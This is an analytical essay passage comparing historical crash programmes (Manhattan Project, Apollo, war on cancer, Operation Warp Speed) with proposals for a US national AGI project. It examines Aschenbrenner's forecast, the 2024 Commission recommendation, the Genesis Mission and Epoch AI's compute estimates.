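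In the energy crisis, fear of a threat did not make up for the lack of one clear goal. President Carter called the effort to deal with the crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but the crisis was mostly about prices, whereas the German threat that prompted the Manhattan Project did not depend on them. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry thought too risky, such as making liquid fuel from coal. Oil became cheaper, the Reagan administration did not support the corporation, and it closed in 1986.

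#### Cancer and the missing science

In January 1971 President Nixon asked for a concentrated effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. Some supporters had wanted an independent cancer authority that would report directly to the White House, but Congress kept the work within the NIH.

The NIH usually gives scientists grants to study questions they choose themselves. The war on cancer made more use of contracts, which set out what a researcher must deliver and when. Contracts work for something like a rocket engine, which a company can promise by a set date, but nobody can promise to find an unknown cause of cancer on schedule. Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues did not report until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in healthy cells,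 a discovery that changed how researchers understood the disease.

The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third because people smoke less, doctors find some cancers earlier, and treatments have improved, partly thanks to government-funded research. The money was not wasted, but the results fell short of a promise modelled on Apollo, since death rates rose for the first twenty years.

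#### Two attempts to build intelligent computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its researchers planned to write knowledge as logical statements and build special computers, each with many processors, to draw conclusions from them. They hoped this would lead to machines that could understand language and give expert advice. They built the computers, but by 1992 ordinary machines had become fast and cheap, and few customers wanted special ones.

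DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project. It aimed to demonstrate a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle followed roads slowly under favourable conditions. The programme also advanced speech recognition, computer vision and parallel computing, but its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, concluded that it did not produce the machine intelligence its founders had wanted.

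The American programme had a government customer, as the Manhattan Project did, and it still fell short of its main goal. This suggests that a guaranteed user is not much help when a necessary method is missing. Decades later, researchers achieved many of the same goals with neural networks, programs that learn from large amounts of data, running on much faster chips. Neither programme had made neural networks its main approach. To do so successfully, each would have needed a director willing to support an unfashionable method and probably another twenty years or more of progress in hardware.

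#### How much did Operation Warp Speed do?

D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues say in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the programme cut the usual vaccine development time from ten years to ten months. The government cannot take credit for all of that. The programme began on 15 May 2020, seven months before American regulators authorised the first vaccine, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. Moderna had already been testing its vaccine in people for two months when the programme began.

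In Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022), a supporter of the programme denied that large federal budgets could solve many other problems as quickly. The programme made no scientific discoveries. The new vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. The science behind this method came from decades of work funded by universities, governments and private investors.

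Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first that American regulators authorised, took no American government money to develop it but accepted an advance order for 100 million doses. Moderna received money for both development and manufacturing. Operation Warp Speed probably helped most by speeding up large-scale supply, because it paid manufacturers to make doses before the trials had ended. If the vaccines had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away.

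### When other people have to adopt the result

The government both paid for the atomic bomb and used it. Mowery and colleagues thought this was the most important reason not to model climate research on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. A new energy technology is useful only if power companies, drivers, farmers and many others around the world choose it. It also has to compete with technologies that people already know how to run and repair.

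A single technical breakthrough would therefore not be enough. New technologies are usually expensive and unreliable at first, as computers were in the 1950s, and they improve as manufacturers learn from users. If the price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage they do, buyers have little reason to put up with these early problems. Mowery and colleagues favoured a carbon tax or a cap with tradable permits, stable funding for many different research groups, and some public support for the first buyers.

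American military support for computing after 1945 has been offered as a better example. Several agencies paid for research at different universities and companies, and the armed forces bought early semiconductors and computers at high prices. They often required a manufacturer to share its methods with a second supplier. As costs fell, civilian sales began to grow in the late 1950s. This shows that one government customer can help start a private market, as long as the product improves enough for others to want it.

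Removing carbon dioxide from the air is an exception to their argument. Few private buyers want to pay for it, since the benefits go to everyone, but a government could buy it directly. D'Souza and colleagues consider it a possible use for the Warp Speed model. The model fits much better here than for electric cars, because a government can buy carbon removal without persuading millions of households to install anything.

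Kendall Hoyt told Dartmouth that a mission can be useful if a problem is socially urgent and ordinary markets cannot solve it. This is a good reason to want a programme, but cancer was also urgent in 1971, so Hoyt's rule still needs a separate check on whether the science is ready. The Institute for Progress paper *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* likewise warns that the model is not a universal solution and succeeded because of specific features of the situation.

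A nanofactory could have one customer or many, depending on what its owner wanted to do with it. A state that wanted an arsenal would need nobody else to adopt the machine, but one that wanted cheap goods for everyone would have to deal with existing manufacturers, safety rules and households that did not trust the product. Adoption might still be quick if the machine were cheap and easy to copy, though early versions would probably be neither.

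### The failures people forget

People who call for new crash programmes often cite the Manhattan Project but rarely cite failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which probably makes success seem more common than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that governments run twenty crash programmes and five succeed, a success rate of 25 percent. If people remember four of the successes but only three of the failures, they will think the rate is 57 percent. Nobody has a complete list of crash programmes from which to calculate the real figures.

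The Soviet Union's attempt to land a person on the Moon failed even though, like Apollo, it had a clear goal, known science and a government customer. Its N1 rocket flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time. The programme had less money than Apollo, started late and suffered from rivalry between its chief designers, and engineers never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground.

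The Office of Scientific Research and Development managed dozens of wartime research programmes, of which fission was only one, according to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. Its medical research contributed to mass-produced penicillin, malaria drugs and a flu vaccine. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, they argue that this wider effort is a better analogy than the Manhattan Project for some present-day problems. They also caution against generalising too much from the Second World War, when the military was ready to use the results and the public accepted sacrifices it might refuse in peacetime.

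The sample of seven programmes is too small to show how much each condition matters, and several conditions usually occur together. They are still useful as warnings. Before a government starts a crash programme, it can check whether:

- people outside the programme could tell that it had succeeded, as they could when a bomb exploded or astronauts returned;
- experimenters have demonstrated the basic process, which nobody had done for a self-copying assembler;
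- the competing methods could fail for different reasons, with no single missing discovery that would stop them all;
- the main shortage is of things money can buy quickly, such as factories and clinical trials, and the necessary experts already exist;
- the government will use the product itself or has a credible plan for getting others to adopt it;
- a delay would cost more than the duplicated work;
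- someone has the authority to close a failing method, and to end the whole programme when it has met its goal or lost its purpose.

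## From nanotechnology to AI: the proposals for a national AGI project

A national AGI project is a programme in which a state funds and directs the development of AGI, alone or through companies. Supporters usually argue that a rival may develop AGI first and that the winner's lead may be too large for anyone to overcome. Supporters of a Nanhattan Project argued similarly about nanotechnology, but the evidence that the AI proposals grew out of that debate is patchy.

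### Links between the two debates

Some people, including Yudkowsky, took part in both. In 2000, a year after arguing about a federal nanotechnology programme on the Extropians list, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It originally planned to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The institute was a small private charity, so Yudkowsky had moved to AI without proposing that a government build it.

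Drexler later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first successful AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. He used the race for the atomic bomb as one of his historical comparisons. In one of his scenarios, a superintelligence attacks humanity with weapons from nanofactories. This is good evidence that ideas from the nanotechnology debate reached people thinking about AI.

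Gubrud's 1997 paper covered both nanotechnology and AGI, but it probably had little influence on early AGI researchers, since even Goertzel had not seen it when he adopted the term "AGI".

The people who called for an actual state programme have weaker links to nanotechnology. Ron Brachman ran AI programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for three years until 2005. He told a DARPA conference in September 2018 that giving an AI system the competence of a three-year-old would probably take "some gigantic Manhattan Project" (Center for Public Integrity, 2018). He said researchers already had expert systems, fairly robust robots and programs that recognised pictures, but had not yet managed to give machines common sense.

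Brachman was describing how hard the problem was. He mentioned no enemy, and a machine with a small child's abilities would be an unlikely goal for a race. He also seems to have been wrong about who would make the progress. In 2022 OpenAI, a private company, released ChatGPT, which could answer many everyday questions that older programs could not. It had none of a three-year-old's physical skills, but it was developed without a government crash programme.

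The comparison appeared in a congressional document two years after Brachman's remark. Lofgren (2020), in *Some problems with the Future of Defense Task Force report*, quotes a recommendation that the United States should win the AI race "using the Manhattan Project as a model". The task force belonged to the House Armed Services Committee, so this version did involve a rival.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) instead traces the idea to Silicon Valley's AI circles, where people had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it widely known in June 2024. Many people in those circles had read Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so some indirect influence from the nanotechnology debate is plausible. But Aschenbrenner's chapter on the subject doesn't mention nanotechnology, and he took his examples directly from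 the history of the bomb, including Szilard's early warnings and the $6,000 for Fermi's research. No one has documented more than a resemblance between the proposals for a state nanotechnology programme and those for a state AGI programme.

### How well AI fits the comparison

A historian and a philosopher of science examined the analogy in 2019, when it was already common. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had called for a crash programme, and others were comparing the AI company DeepMind to the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, listed these differences:

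- physicists had done most of the hard science before 1942, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence;
- the bomb was a clearly defined technical problem, and everyone knew after the first test that it had worked, whereas researchers don't agree on how to recognise AGI;
- refugees from Europe and the demands of war had brought many of the world's best physicists into one effort, while AI experts worked for competing companies;
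- no government was spending anything like the Manhattan Project's budget on a single AI project;
- fear of a Nazi bomb gave the scientists an urgency that AI researchers lacked.

The point about money is now out of date, although the spending is private. In early 2025 Microsoft alone expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, nearly three times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project in 2025 dollars. The urgency has also grown, at least in Washington, where officials now routinely describe AI as a race with China.

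The point about science is harder to assess. AI companies still have no theory of intelligence, but they have "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with more data, more computing and a larger size. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers measure its errors by the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 2 bits.

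A common form of scaling law is L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b), where C is the amount of computing, L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent, and halving that part takes about a million times as much computing. Developers can use curves like this to plan an expensive model before they build it.

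A scaling law is a much better guide than Brachman had in 2018, and in one respect it resembles Frisch and Peierls's calculation for uranium. But they calculated a threshold, the critical mass, whereas a scaling law predicts only a model's loss, and nobody knows at what loss, if any, a language model becomes AGI. The director of a national AGI project could therefore predict how much the next $100 billion would lower the loss, but not whether it would produce AGI.

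Martin and Halina thought the electrical grid was a better comparison than the bomb. The grid grew piecemeal, mostly through private companies, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They accepted one similarity to the Manhattan Project, warning that AI researchers who join a national project might also have little say in what happens to the result. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon of war, and the government used it anyway.

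### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his recommendation

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains the best-known version of the proposal. In its part *IV. The Project*, he predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would begin by 2027 or 2028. He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he was predicting what the government would do rather than recommending it.

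He expected it to happen roughly as follows. AI would make startling advances in 2025 and 2026 and bring the largest technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue. At some point a system would frighten people, perhaps by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems without human help. In 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would turn sombre and start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading companies would then more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

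His model for this sudden change was the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power seemed alarmed, but within weeks much of the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10 percent of GDP. This shows that Congress can find enormous sums quickly, but most of the money went to households, businesses and local governments that already existed and knew how to spend it. Merging several rival companies into one laboratory would be much more complicated than sending them cheques.

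Aschenbrenner compared the likely arrangement for the merged project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies that own the computers, so it would not have to be literal nationalisation. He pointed out that such an arrangement would give private companies an unusually large role in something as dangerous as he expected superintelligence to be, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

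He also wanted the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, arguing that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman did know almost nothing about it until he became president, but Henry Wallace, the vice president before him, attended the October 1941 meeting at which Roosevelt approved the faster programme.

Although Aschenbrenner stressed the forecast, he plainly wanted the project as well. He called it the only sane option and gave several reasons:

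- Superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, so it should be under the same democratic control as the armed forces. He thought the head of a private company that had it might be able to overthrow the US government.
- Companies could not protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service. The essential part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model.
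- Competing companies would be tempted to hurry past safety problems. A single project with a clear lead could afford to spend some of it on checking whether its systems were safe.
- The United States would need to form an alliance of democracies and stop other countries and terrorists from developing superintelligence. Countries that agreed not to build their own would get a share of the peaceful benefits, as they did under the Atoms for Peace programme for nuclear energy.

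These are reasons a government *should* start a project, but they do little to show that it *will*. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and clumsy. If the forecast is right, it makes more sense to argue about when a project starts and who runs it than about whether to have one. He accepted this and concluded that an early start would be better because it would leave a couple of years to improve security and organise the merged laboratory. Drexler made a similar case for haste in 2001, when he thought somebody was bound to develop molecular manufacturing.

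Distinguishing the forecast from the recommendation also matters because officials who believe that a project is inevitable may stop comparing it with the alternatives, and the forecast can then help bring the project about. An official body recommended such a project five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared.

### Is The Project inevitable?

Much of the case against inevitability relies on a comparison with electricity. Every modern army depends on electricity, and a country without it would quickly lose a war. Yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity or steel, or, for the most part, for computers. Armies buy from these industries. They keep particular designs secret, such as the engine of a stealth bomber, and leave the earlier stages of production to ordinary companies.

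The same might work for AI. An army could buy a commercial general model and combine it with secret data, special software and its own weapons, which a rival with the same model would still lack. Whether this is enough depends on how much work the army has to do after buying the model. If a general model is like electric current, useful only when connected to a machine, the government can leave its development to companies. But if the model could design weapons and plan a war with hardly any additions, officials would have a much stronger reason to take control.

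The electricity comparison has a serious problem, however, because a thief can copy an AI model but not a power station. A copied model, like the specification of Phoenix's nanofactory, would give a thief with enough chips to run it something close to the complete product. Developing a leading model also takes very expensive chips in a few large data centres, so a government can control development more easily than the thousands of later uses. Both facts favour more government involvement at an early stage than electricity needed, but strict security rules for private companies would also deal with the risk of theft.

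Aschenbrenner's forecast is also easier to defend in its weak form than in its strong form, because "some form of" government project could mean quite little. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If those count, the forecast came true two years early. The strong form requires officials to decide that ordinary contracts and regulation are inadequate, the companies to merge, Congress to fund the project, and the researchers to agree to move. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 0.8^4, or about 41 percent, which is high enough to make preparation well worthwhile but far from certain.

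In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure that he examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. The political predictions had done much worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. The government had actually loosened its controls on technology exports. Dubach called this verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028.

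Aschenbrenner expected the second group of predictions to follow from the first, because he thought officials would take over once they saw how powerful AI had become. So far, AI has advanced at about the pace he expected, but the government has left the companies in charge. He could reply that officials have only just become frightened. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* described alarm among lawmakers of both parties after researchers warned that AI could kill humanity within a decade. This alarm is close to the change of mood he predicted for that year.

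### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

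They defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are two different standards, whereas the Manhattan Project had a clear goal, a working atomic bomb. A system could be as good as an ordinary accountant, lawyer and programmer without surpassing the best mathematician alive. The second standard is close to what most writers call superintelligence, and a programme that aimed at the first might finish years earlier.

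The recommendation has two parts. In the first, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to start building a plant that will take four years to finish. A long contract would remove much of that risk.

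In the second part, the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest level in the system the government uses to put urgent defence orders ahead of others. A supplier has to fill DX orders before orders with the lower "DO" rating, and both before ordinary commercial ones. If a chip company could make a million AI chips in a quarter and the government placed a DX order for 300,000, other customers would have to share the remaining 700,000. The Manhattan Project's original AA-3 rating was much weaker, and Groves had to press officials for a higher one.

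Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the government could put itself first in line for chips, space in existing data centres, AI models and electrical transformers. It could not seize private property, but Ball thought its powers came close to command and control over anything the project needed. He thought the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

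Ball's main complaint was that the commissioners had hardly argued for the proposal. The report is nearly 800 pages long and has a detailed chapter on technological competition with China, but as far as Ball could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere outside the recommendation. He suspected that some of the commissioners or staff had inserted it to see how the public would react. He also thought the wording did not sound like the rest of the report. In the version he quoted, AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, whereas the Commission's executive summary has "surpass". The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, similarly called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

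Ball listed questions that a serious proposal would have to answer. Would general models give an army a decisive advantage, or are they more like electricity and computers? Who would choose between the companies' different technical methods? Could the many foreigners who work at these companies join an American Manhattan Project? He also doubted that the United States would win a race between governments, and quoted the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months if it concentrated its resources.

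Ball was less reliable on the technology. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and wondered whether the biggest data centres would be necessary. Companies later built them, and their models improved greatly, partly because developers let them use more computing on each question, a method he had mentioned as an alternative. This does not weaken his complaint about the missing argument, because the commissioners had made no case about the technology.

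Two of them later gave some reasons. In an interview with Axios (2025), Michael Kuiken said he had put the idea to his colleagues himself, which makes Ball's suspicion that it was inserted more plausible. Kuiken thought the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for its intelligence agencies to report that it had fallen behind. He spoke shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with the quality of its models.

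Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. Most Americans would probably agree, but the question was whether any government could control it. He also said that the Manhattan Project, like Apollo, had worked through contracts with industry. That is partly right. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, but the Army owned the plants and Groves could tell DuPont what to build. The Commission, by contrast, left it to the executive branch to decide how its programme would work.

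A president who wanted more control might already have the legal power to take it. A footnote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, the law behind the priority ratings. Under the Act, the president can make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and can control how they distribute essential supplies. If the government took most of the available AI chips for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the effect would be much like nationalisation. The footnote presents this only as a possibility, and a company that lost its chips would very likely go to court.

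### What the US government has done since

Chris Wright, who became energy secretary in February 2025, soon began describing the AI race as a second Manhattan Project. The comparison suits his department better than most, since it inherited laboratories from the original project. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to lead the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in scientific research. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

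The Genesis Mission is not a national AGI project, and Trump did not mention AGI in the order that launched it. He told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories, and gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the overall aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research, which is worthwhile but much harder to measure than whether a bomb explodes.

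*Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and Apollo in scale. Nothing in the order supports that comparison. Trump made the work "subject to available appropriations", so Congress would have to fund it through the normal budget. Other agencies were to take part through the National Science and Technology Council, which also coordinates the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Apart from the Energy Department's control of the platform, the Genesis Mission looks more like that initiative than like the Manhattan Project.

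On 29 September 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*). The new term covers today's AI, so an official who promises American leadership in "Super Intelligence" isn't necessarily promising to build a superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

The same day, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as effectively letting the industry police itself. The accord takes a different approach from a national AGI project, in which the government would direct the companies.

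On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It is a task force of officials and, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out, will not work as a research laboratory. Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the group's charter, reports that it will review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, then recommend better ways to respond under existing powers.

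Clayton's own reasoning is closer to the case for a Manhattan Project. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. In this statement, he does not address Yudkowsky's old worry that official recognition of nanotechnology would itself start an arms race.

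### Which features each one borrowed

Of the six features of the Manhattan Project that a proposal might borrow, only Aschenbrenner's has nearly all:

| Feature | Aschenbrenner's Project | The Commission's programme | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared rival | China | China | A "race for global technology dominance", with no country named | America's adversaries, chiefly China |
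| Science already understood | Partly, through scaling laws | Assumed without argument | Varies among the challenges | No technology to develop |
| One defined product | Superintelligence | AGI, with two standards | No, at least 20 challenges | No, a report on policy |
| Money without normal limits | Trillions of dollars | Funding over several years, with no total | No, normal budgets | None announced |
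| Secrecy | Strict, with researchers at a secure site | Not in the recommendation | Security rules, but many outside partners | No, Trump announced it publicly |
| Single command | Yes, under the government | Left to the executive branch | Energy Department for the platform, White House for coordination | Clayton coordinates, but does not command the companies |

Each of the government's two efforts has a single official with some authority, but neither official can tell OpenAI or Google what to build. Neither effort has brought the companies into one project or received anything like a wartime budget.

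Clayton's task force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. A recommendation to give AI chips a DX rating, or to ask Congress for several years of funding, would move the United States towards the Commission's programme. An attempt to merge the companies' research teams would be the clearest sign of a move towards Aschenbrenner's.

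## What a national AGI project could add to private effort

The case for a national AGI project depends partly on what a government could supply that AI companies lack. The Manhattan Project supplied almost everything, because no company in 1942 had a plant that could make bomb fuel. AI companies already have money, chips and researchers, so a national project would have to add much more of these, combine them better, or provide something only a state has.

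### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has the most detailed estimate of what such a project could achieve. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) concluded that, with enough money and political support, it could train a model using 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and 500 times as many as xAI used for Grok 3, the largest training run at the time. Berg and Ho did not recommend or predict such a project.

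They imagined the government starting the project, pooling the companies' computers, and spending as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. The calculation goes as follows:

- The project spends 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion, in each of three years, and 80 percent of the money goes on hardware.
- A dollar spent on the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second. This improves by 30 percent a year, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99, times as much as the first year's.
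- The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their top speed.
- The developers use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29.

This is only about 5,600 times GPT-4's total. The figure of 10,000 is higher because Berg and Ho also used a second method, extending the trend in Nvidia's sales. They estimated that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware and end up with the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They thought these chips could do about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, though I get about 1.9 × 10^29 at 40 percent of top speed with 8-bit numbers. Their final figure lies between the results of the two methods.

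Some assumptions matter much more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the first method. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the project needs most of its chips for experiments and running finished models.

| Change | Size of the training run, compared with GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| None | 5,600 times |
| A dollar never buys more computing than in the first year | 4,200 times |
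| Spending is 0.4 percent of GDP | 2,800 times |
| Developers use 16-bit numbers | 2,800 times |
| Only a quarter of the chips are free for the run | 1,400 times |

Aschenbrenner doubted that chips' performance per dollar would keep improving quickly. In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of Situational Awareness, he estimated that it would improve perhaps 1.5 times with each two-year generation of Nvidia chips, or about 22 percent a year. Using 22 percent instead of 30 makes the training run only 7 percent smaller.

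The share of GDP matters more. Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8 percent is for all of NASA, while Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, peaked at 0.4 percent. The figure may be too high even for NASA. Stine gives NASA's peak funding as $4.5 billion, of which $3 billion went to Apollo, so if Apollo took 0.4 percent of GDP, NASA took about 0.6 percent.

The date can no longer be met, since the three years of spending had to begin in 2025 and no such project exists. If one began in January 2027, it would finish buying chips at the end of 2029. The largest private training runs might be as big by then without it. Grok 3's training run used 4 × 10^26 operations in early 2025. If the largest runs grew fourfold each year from there, a trend Epoch thought could last until the end of the decade, they would reach 2 × 10^29 in the second half of 2029. The later project would have better chips than Berg and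 Ho assumed, but most of its advantage would have to come from pooling.

### The companies' money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend more on data centres than any other American companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their plans for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting things such as buildings and computers. At the end of October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Berg and Ho's project would spend a similar amount, $732 billion, over three years.

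The historical shares are worth more in today's larger economy. Berg and Ho's figures imply an American GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP was growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation. If it grew by 5 or 6 percent a year over the fifteen months after mid-2025, it reached about $32.6 trillion.

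| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| Apollo at its peak | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| All of NASA at its peak, on Berg and Ho's figure | 0.8% | $260 billion |
| The four companies' plans for 2026 | 2.2% | $720–740 billion |

The companies therefore planned to spend more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Not all of this spending is for AI or for use in the United States. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about 65 percent of its capital expenditure in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and the like. But even if only half the four companies' total went to AI in the United States, it would be nearly three times the Manhattan Project's share. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, enough to cover the Manhattan Project's entire inflation-adjusted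 cost roughly every two weeks.

The government's effort is tiny by comparison. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the Genesis Mission, reports federal commitments of more than $5 billion. The four companies spend that in a little over two days. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19. The government may be supporting science well this way, but it isn't trying to outspend the AI industry.

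So private effort does not need public money, at least for now. Berg and Ho's calculation also supports this, because the $244 billion a year they assumed for the project is close to the $230 billion they expected American buyers to spend on AI hardware anyway.

That could change if investors lose patience. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion. After the results came out, the four companies' combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion.

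A government that feared a collapse in investment could offer loans or promise to buy computing time, which would be a much smaller commitment than a national project. The companies did not seem to expect a shortage of private money soon. They were planning to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought a combined total of $1 trillion was likely. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to spend $278 billion that year alone, about as much as NASA's peak share.

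### Chips

Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). When suppliers can't deliver any faster, another $130 billion from a government will mostly raise prices or take equipment from other buyers.

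A national project could pool the chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimated that this would multiply the computing power available to the largest project by four or five. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, that increase equals about one year of growth. It could happen only once, because the merger would leave no rivals' chips to add.

The companies use many of their chips to serve paying customers. Pooling those chips for training would cut off revenue that helps pay for new ones. Google's own chips, called TPUs, would also be hard to use alongside Nvidia's in a single training run.

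The figure of 27 million H100-equivalents looks less extravagant than it did in 2025. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Somala and You estimate that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, projected that industry would have enough capacity by 2030 to use 100 million H100-equivalents in training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. On that forecast, companies will probably pass 27 million without a national project.

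Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan might prompt the United States to start a national AGI project. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the government might then be pooling a supply of them that had almost stopped growing.

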